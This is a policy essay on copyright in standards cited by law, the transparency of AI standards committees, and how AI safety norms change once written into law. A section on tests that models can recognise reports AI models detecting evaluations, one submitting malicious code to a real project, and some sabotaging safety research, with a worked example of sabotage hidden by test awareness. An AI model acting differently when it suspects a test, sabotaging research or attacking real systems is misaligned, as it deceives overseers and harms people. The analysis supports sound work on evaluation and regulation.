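ISO and the IEC are contesting free access to their standards in the EU's General Court. On 27 September 2024 the European Commission decided to release some of the standards to people who had requested them, and on 6 December the two organisations sued to annul that decision. According to the General Court's *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (2025), they argue that the toy ruling covered only European harmonised standards, that the Commission copied their work without permission or fair compensation, and that disclosure damages the EU's international relations because the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade relies on ISO and IEC standards.

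They also object that the Commission would send the standards to anyone in the world, including people not bound by EU law. This is the most important point for exporters, because a manufacturer in Vietnam that sells to Europe needs the standard as much as its German competitor does.

The case was apparently still pending in early December 2026. The cigarette ruling weakens the first argument because it required free access to ISO's own methods, but the EU must pay for that access, which strengthens the claim for compensation.

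### The American cases

American courts have reached similar results through fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's permission. They had earlier disagreed on whether a standard keeps its copyright once a government adopts it. The Second and Ninth Circuits decided that adoption does not automatically end copyright, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025). In 2002, however, the Fifth Circuit held that a model building code enters the public domain when towns make it law. Since 2018 courts have tended to leave that question open and ask whether the copying was fair.

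Public.Resource.Org, the group from the toy case, posted hundreds of incorporated standards online, and ASTM and two other publishers sued it. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that posting them was fair use. The decision depended on the facts of the case, including the group's non-profit status, so a company could not be sure of the same protection.

In April 2024 the company UpCodes began publishing ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium in its online library of building codes. All ten are part of the International Building Code, a model code that Philadelphia and many other places have adopted. ASTM asked for an order to take them down, and the Third Circuit refused on 7 April 2026.

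The judges found that UpCodes copied the standards for a different purpose from ASTM's. ASTM publishes standards to tell industry about current best practice, while UpCodes posts the editions in force to show people what the law is. UpCodes could copy the standards whole, including the notes and appendices, because these help people comply. The judges found the effect on ASTM's sales harder to assess. Free copies can replace paid ones, but ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards, and there was little evidence of how much it earns from the editions that laws refer to.

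That reasoning supports free access most strongly where the law refers to an outdated edition. The American crib rule refers to the 2025 edition, which is ASTM's current one, so a free copy would compete directly with what ASTM sells to manufacturers. Free copies could therefore cost the publisher more when a regulator keeps its references up to date.

The Third Circuit ruled only that ASTM was unlikely to win, and a trial could produce better evidence on lost sales. The judges also accepted that unlimited copying could threaten ASTM's ability to write new standards if the copying caused serious economic harm.

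Standards bodies want Congress to settle the matter with the Pro Codes Act. Under the bill, a publisher would keep its copyright in an incorporated standard if it put the text online in searchable form for free. It would not have to let people print or download the text. An earlier version won a majority in the House of Representatives in July 2024 but not the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. As of April 2026, the bill was before both chambers.

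Gesmer and Updegrove (2026), in *IBR and Fair Use*, support the bill but think it could fail in court. UpCodes won without disputing that ASTM's copyright was valid, and the bill does not mention fair use. The two lawyers want Congress to remove the fair use defence where a publisher has posted the standard for free, but concede this could raise constitutional questions.

### Would free access end the funding?

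Defenders of charging for standards argue that somebody has to pay for them and that buyers are a better source than taxpayers. ANSI (2026), which coordinates American standards bodies, says recent rulings raise serious concerns about whether the system can last. Kanevskaia points out that ANSI's European counterparts also rely on sales. A publisher that lost the income from every standard a legislature adopted would have a reason to avoid writing standards that legislatures might want.

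Nobody has published the figures needed to measure the size of the threat to publishers. Bremer found that few private American standards enter federal regulations, so most of a publisher's catalogue would be unaffected. However, the incorporated standards could be among its best sellers, since the law gives people a reason to buy them.

Some bodies already fund their work without selling the texts. ETSI gives its standards away and relies mainly on members' fees, and NIST publishes its guidance at public expense. In CircleID's *A threat to Europe's digital human rights stewardship*, a critic of the lawsuit describes ISO and the IEC as among the last standards bodies to keep such texts behind paywalls. Membership fees give more influence to companies that can afford to join, and public money gives more to governments.

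The EU's Court of Justice has partly answered the question by making the EU pay for standards. The Commission's head of standards policy told a hearing in March 2026 that the revised standardisation rules should put the Court's rulings on access to standards into effect, according to the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body. The rulings are therefore more likely to change who pays for standards than to end standard-setting.

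### Which AI texts people can read

Most of the AI texts that legislators have used so far are free:

| Text | Access |
|---|---|
| NIST framework and its generative AI profile | Free from NIST |
| GPAI Code of Practice | Free from the European Commission |
| EN 304 223, on AI security | Free from ETSI |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems | On sale |
| EN 18286, on quality management | On sale, but the Commission must disclose it on request |

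The last entry follows from the Commission's account of the law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law, and says they become part of it when they are cited in the Official Journal. EN 18286 was cited in October 2026. The Commission does not have to release drafts, but anyone can review and comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

Access is therefore a minor problem for frontier AI for now, but it would become a serious one if ISO and the IEC wrote the standard method for testing dangerous capabilities and other countries made it compulsory. European rulings would not oblige the governments of Vietnam or Kenya to provide free copies.

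### Who sits on the committees

ISO lists the countries that belong to its joint AI subcommittee with the IEC, but not the individual experts or their employers, so the public can't find out how many of the people drafting a standard work for the companies that will have to follow it. Each participating country has one vote, and ANSI runs the secretariat.

The European committee, Joint Technical Committee 21, is hardly more open. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members and found that about 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies. According to the Commission, the committee's own questionnaire of March 2025 showed instead that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

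Both figures could be right if many of the "independents" are consultants. Outsiders cannot check, because the results are on a platform that requires a login. The questionnaire also covered nationality, but the Commission passed on no figures by country, and it holds no official statistics on participation. Its officials can see which national standards body appointed an expert, but not who employs them. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal other participants' identities or employers without consent.

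EU law gives a recognised role in standard-setting to four organisations, which represent small firms, consumers, trade unions and the environment. SBS, the small-business body, leads the working group that developed EN 18286. The trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation mostly follows the work. None of the four can vote on the final text, which is up to the national standards bodies. The EU gives them an average of about €4.2 million a year in total for work on all kinds of standards, not only those on AI.

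Seven Commission officials also attend as observers. They explain the AI Act and comment on drafts but do not write the text or vote. For AI standards, the Commission's own staff do the final assessment instead of the outside consultants it often uses. According to CEN and CENELEC, ANEC wants a permanent team of this kind to assess all harmonised standards.

### What the Ombudsman asked for

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, about how the EU develops AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, committee minutes and working documents, as it does for its own expert groups, and to require consultants to disclose their clients.

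The Commission replied that the expert-group rules would not work for standards because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. This would exclude every company that sells AI systems and deprive the committee of technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but it does not justify keeping affiliations secret, since a company's engineer can take part under the company's name. The Commission also argued that the toy ruling does not cover drafts and minutes because they are not law, and that releasing drafting material would harm the standards bodies commercially.

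In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court of Justice had taken no position on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked her staff to find out whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November. According to the summary in the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make those bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. She announced this on 27 November as a request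 to the Commission.

The Commission does not have to follow an Ombudsman's suggestions. Its October 2026 proposal on standardisation would have more effect if Parliament and the Council keep the provision requiring standards organisations to publish who took part in each standard.

### What an outsider can do

Suppose CEN and CENELEC turn Standard T into a harmonised standard and the Commission cites it. A Canadian developer thinks the 200 hours of testing are badly designed, and so do the Canadian government and a researcher in Nairobi. They have few ways to object:

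| Route | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on the draft | Anyone, through a European national standards body | The committee can reject the comment |
| Formal objection after citation | EU member states and the European Parliament | The Commission decides |
| Complaint to the Ombudsman | People who live in the EU or are its citizens, and organisations registered there | Recommendations do not bind |
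| Complaint at the WTO | Member governments | The rules may not cover AI models |
| Use of another test method | Any developer | The developer must prove that it is adequate |

The developer has the best position of the three. It can send an engineer to a national committee through a European subsidiary, as American technology companies do, or it can decline to follow the standard. The Canadian government can raise the matter with the EU in the WTO committee, where members regularly discuss each other's technical rules. The researcher can comment on the draft but has no recourse afterwards. A foreigner has somewhat more access in the American system, since ASTM admits members from any country and anyone may comment on a federal agency's proposed rule.

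Being able to read a standard does not help much with changing it. The Dutch foundation won free access to the ISO methods, but not the right to have cigarettes measured differently. A researcher who could read Standard T could check whether a developer had done its 200 hours, but could not make the AI Office use a better test.

If a country has put a foreign standard into its law, its citizens can ask their legislature to change the text or drop it. The Quebec machine shop that has to meet NIST's security requirements can't do this, because its duty comes from a contract. It can comment on NIST's drafts, as anyone can, but the Canadian parliament cannot amend the contract clause.

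## How are AI safety norms distorted when they are copied into law?

A norm can work differently once it becomes law, even if legislators copy it word for word. A developer that publishes a safety framework voluntarily may want to look more careful than its competitors. Once a statute requires the framework and punishes departures from it, the developer has a reason to promise less.

### Companies that write their own benchmark

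*The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, an article in the American law and policy forum Just Security, explains how companies end up writing the rules that bind them. A law sets a general requirement, such as accuracy or human oversight, and leaves the details to standards that do not exist yet. The company cannot wait for those standards, so it documents its own interpretation. When a dispute reaches a regulator or court, that document may be the only detailed account of what the requirement means.

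A Just Security article proposes judging any AI rule by whether a regulator can use it to hold a company to a standard the company did not choose. American employment law once met this condition. Guidelines from 1978 treat a hiring test as suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of another's, and employers cannot choose a more convenient fraction. If 60% of men and 40% of women pass, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, so the employer normally has to show that the test predicts job performance. But the agencies wrote the guidelines for paper tests, and the article argues that companies selling AI hiring tools are now filling the gaps themselves.

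The outside audits in Illinois are only a partial check because they test whether developers kept their own promises. Suppose one developer promises 200 hours of expert testing and does 150, while another promises 50 and does 50. The auditor must report the first developer's shortfall, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. The second developer gets a clean report despite doing a third as much testing. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" because it does not evaluate whether the safeguards are adequate.

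The audit is still independent on the narrower question of whether a developer kept its promises, though legislators had to work to make it so. In May 2026 the Republican leader in the Illinois senate, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbour from being the auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The final text requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence.

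Defenders of this approach compare it to securities law. The law firm Akerman notes that Illinois makes developers disclose their practices and leaves the public to judge, rather than deciding which models are good or bad. The comparison is imperfect because an investor who misjudges a company's disclosures loses their own money, whereas the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker. A better defence is that nobody yet agrees on what an adequate safeguard is, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects the audits to produce the expertise and methods that a stricter law would need.

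The problem gets worse when another country copies the wording. If a country with no frontier developers required "industry best practices", it would be adopting the practices of a few foreign companies, which could change them without consulting it.

### Certificates for procedures

Colorado's 2024 act would have let a company use ISO/IEC 42001 in its defence, although that standard covers the company's procedures, not how its models behave. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for ISO 27001, the information security standard, in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*. ISO 27001 governs how a company manages security, whereas AI rules have to govern how a deployed model behaves, and a model may respond differently to prompts that nobody tried before certification.

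A manufacturer can hold a quality certificate even if the certifier has never tested its product, as a European medical scandal showed. The German body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never had the implants tested. In 2010 French authorities found that the company had been using cheap industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the devices, though it had to act on evidence of a problem.

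Research on older management standards is more encouraging. In a 2010 study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, David Levine and Michael Toffel found that those that adopted ISO 9001 were more likely to survive than similar companies that did not, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell only slightly. Toffel and two colleagues later found that certification to OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard, cut injuries and illnesses by about a fifth.

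A management standard can therefore improve safety when safety is its subject. But this evidence applies only loosely to frontier AI. Workplace injuries are common enough that researchers could compare injury rates at certified workplaces with those at others. The disasters that frontier AI laws aim to prevent are rare or have never happened. ISO/IEC 42001 was also published only in December 2023, so even a good study of it would cover a short period.

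The rarity of disasters is also the best argument for checking procedures. Aviation regulators inspect an airline's maintenance records without waiting for crashes. A certificate is similarly useful evidence, as long as the law does not accept it in place of tests on the model.

### Tests that models can recognise

A crib behaves the same in a laboratory as in a nursery, so the ASTM test keeps its meaning. But Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in about 11 million of its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas AI models can become able to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

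The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. The figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was in one, or whether considering the possibility changed its behaviour.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of one of its models during automated tests of its behaviour. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or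 in which direction.

The effect on a legal test could be large. Suppose a law adopts a test from Standard T and bars the release of any model that attempts sabotage in more than 1 per cent of runs. A model would attempt sabotage in 10 per cent of real tasks, but never does so when it suspects a test:

| Share of test runs in which the model suspects a test | Measured sabotage rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
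| 0% | 10% | Fails |
| 50% | 5% | Fails |
| 96% | 0.4% | Passes |

The model is equally dangerous in all three rows. The example is extreme. A real model may behave only a little better under test, or no better, but a regulator who saw only the measured rate could not tell which case applied.

In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. In replays of the scenario, AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often but mentioned more often that they were being tested. In separate tests of whether models would continue sabotaging safety research, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI warned readers to interpret these results cautiously, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations. Under a statutory limit on the sabotage rate, Opus 4.7 would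 have passed regardless of this warning.

Updating the reference helps when a law names an old edition of the boiler code, but it may not help with an AI test, because the newest edition can have the same flaw. Publishing a test adds a further risk, because it may end up in a model's training data. Tests that rely on reading a model's written reasoning are also becoming less useful. AISI found that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes.

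Bad test results are still informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the July incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. A law can therefore reasonably use these tests to stop a release, but a presumption of conformity for every model that passes would be much harder to justify.

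### Safe harbours that limit effort

A safe harbour can turn a standard's minimum requirement into the most that developers do. Suppose a developer has done the 200 hours of testing that Standard T requires, and another 100 hours would cost $50,000 and reduce the damages it expects to pay by $80,000. The extra testing is worth the money if there is no safe harbour. With a complete safe harbour, the developer already expects to pay no damages after 200 hours, so further testing would save it nothing.

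The US Supreme Court enforced a ceiling of this kind in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier was injured driving a 1987 Honda Accord with no driver's airbag. The federal safety standard required carmakers to fit airbags or other automatic restraints in only some of that year's cars, because the government wanted to introduce them gradually. The court held by five votes to four that Geier could not sue Honda for leaving the airbag out.

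The Illinois General Assembly's act sets no such ceiling, because it leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place. It also encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their reports on each model.

Supporters of safe harbours can reply that most companies start below the standard. If nine companies increase their testing from 50 hours to 200 and a tenth company cuts its testing from 600 to 200, total testing rises from 1,050 hours to 2,000. That is probably a good trade for ordinary products, but it may not be for frontier AI, because the company that cut its testing could be the one with the most capable model.

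### Duties that a regulator cannot check

A legislature can copy a duty to test models for almost nothing, but checking the tests is expensive. AISI says it has more than 30 technical staff, substantial computing resources and priority access to the top models. Even so, it had to pause its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after the July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design before resuming most of the tests around the start of October.

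An evaluator without legal powers depends on the access and information the developer offers. METR (2026), an American non-profit, assessed an early version of Mythos 5.2 using access to the model and some information from Anthropic. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these terms and has since published an assessment based on much more internal information. A regulator in a small country has less bargaining power than METR.

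Kenya's data protection regulator lacked three-quarters of the resources it needed, which shows what can happen when a country copies a foreign law without funding its enforcement. Regulating frontier AI would strain such an agency more. An official can read a company's privacy policy, but checking a claim about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks requires rerunning the tests or understanding them well enough to find any flaws.

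Countries can share this work. AISI agreed with Australia's AI safety institute in May 2026 to collaborate on evaluation practices and share findings, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on cooperation in June. A country could go further and accept another government's test results, as Britain accepts Singapore's labels for connected devices. It would have to make sure the tests covered its own languages, since translating a question can change the result.

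### What drafters can do

To reduce circularity, Just Security proposes that technical and legal staff draft each provision together, instead of one group reviewing the other's text. It also recommends that research funders support frameworks both groups can use, but says these changes alone would not close the gap. A stronger remedy is to let a regulator reject a weak standard. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can veto a new ASTM crib standard, and the European Commission withheld part of the presumption of conformity from its wireless security standards. The Illinois act gives no official a similar power to reject a framework that covers every required topic but makes only weak commitments.

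A law that refers to a management standard can also require a result. The EU's specification for HIV tests, for example, sets a minimum accuracy. For AI, a law could require ISO/IEC 42001 procedures and separately limit how often a model may give dangerous help in tests. After the implant scandal, the EU required certifiers of medical devices to visit manufacturers unannounced at least every five years and test samples of their devices. AI auditors could similarly test the version of a model that customers actually use.

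Where a test may lose its meaning, the law could state the required property and let the regulator approve test methods, with the questions kept secret. Each approval could expire after a set period, such as a year, unless the regulator renewed it. But if the regulator missed a renewal, companies would have no approved way to comply. Late standards have already led the EU to postpone its rules for high-risk AI. The law could also require developers to report how often the model appeared to detect that it was being tested. Wasi and colleagues want modular, versioned protocols so that standards can change with the technology.

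A safe harbour can require companies to keep up with changes to the standard. Ohio's data protection act of 2018 gives companies a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if their security reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. When the framework changes, they have a year to conform to the new version. A frontier AI law could also deny the defence to a developer whose own tests had revealed the danger, which would keep some pressure on companies that already meet the standard.

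A country that copies the duties Illinois places on developers could also copy two of its provisions for building capacity. The state's emergency management agency must charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the act. From 2029, it must also report every year and recommend any changes to the law.

Smaller countries may not be able to collect such fees from foreign developers. They could start with duties that take little expertise to check, such as publishing a framework and reporting incidents on time. They could also accept a foreign institute's test results for a fixed period. A power to reject standards would be less useful to them, because an agency needs technical staff to recognise a bad standard.
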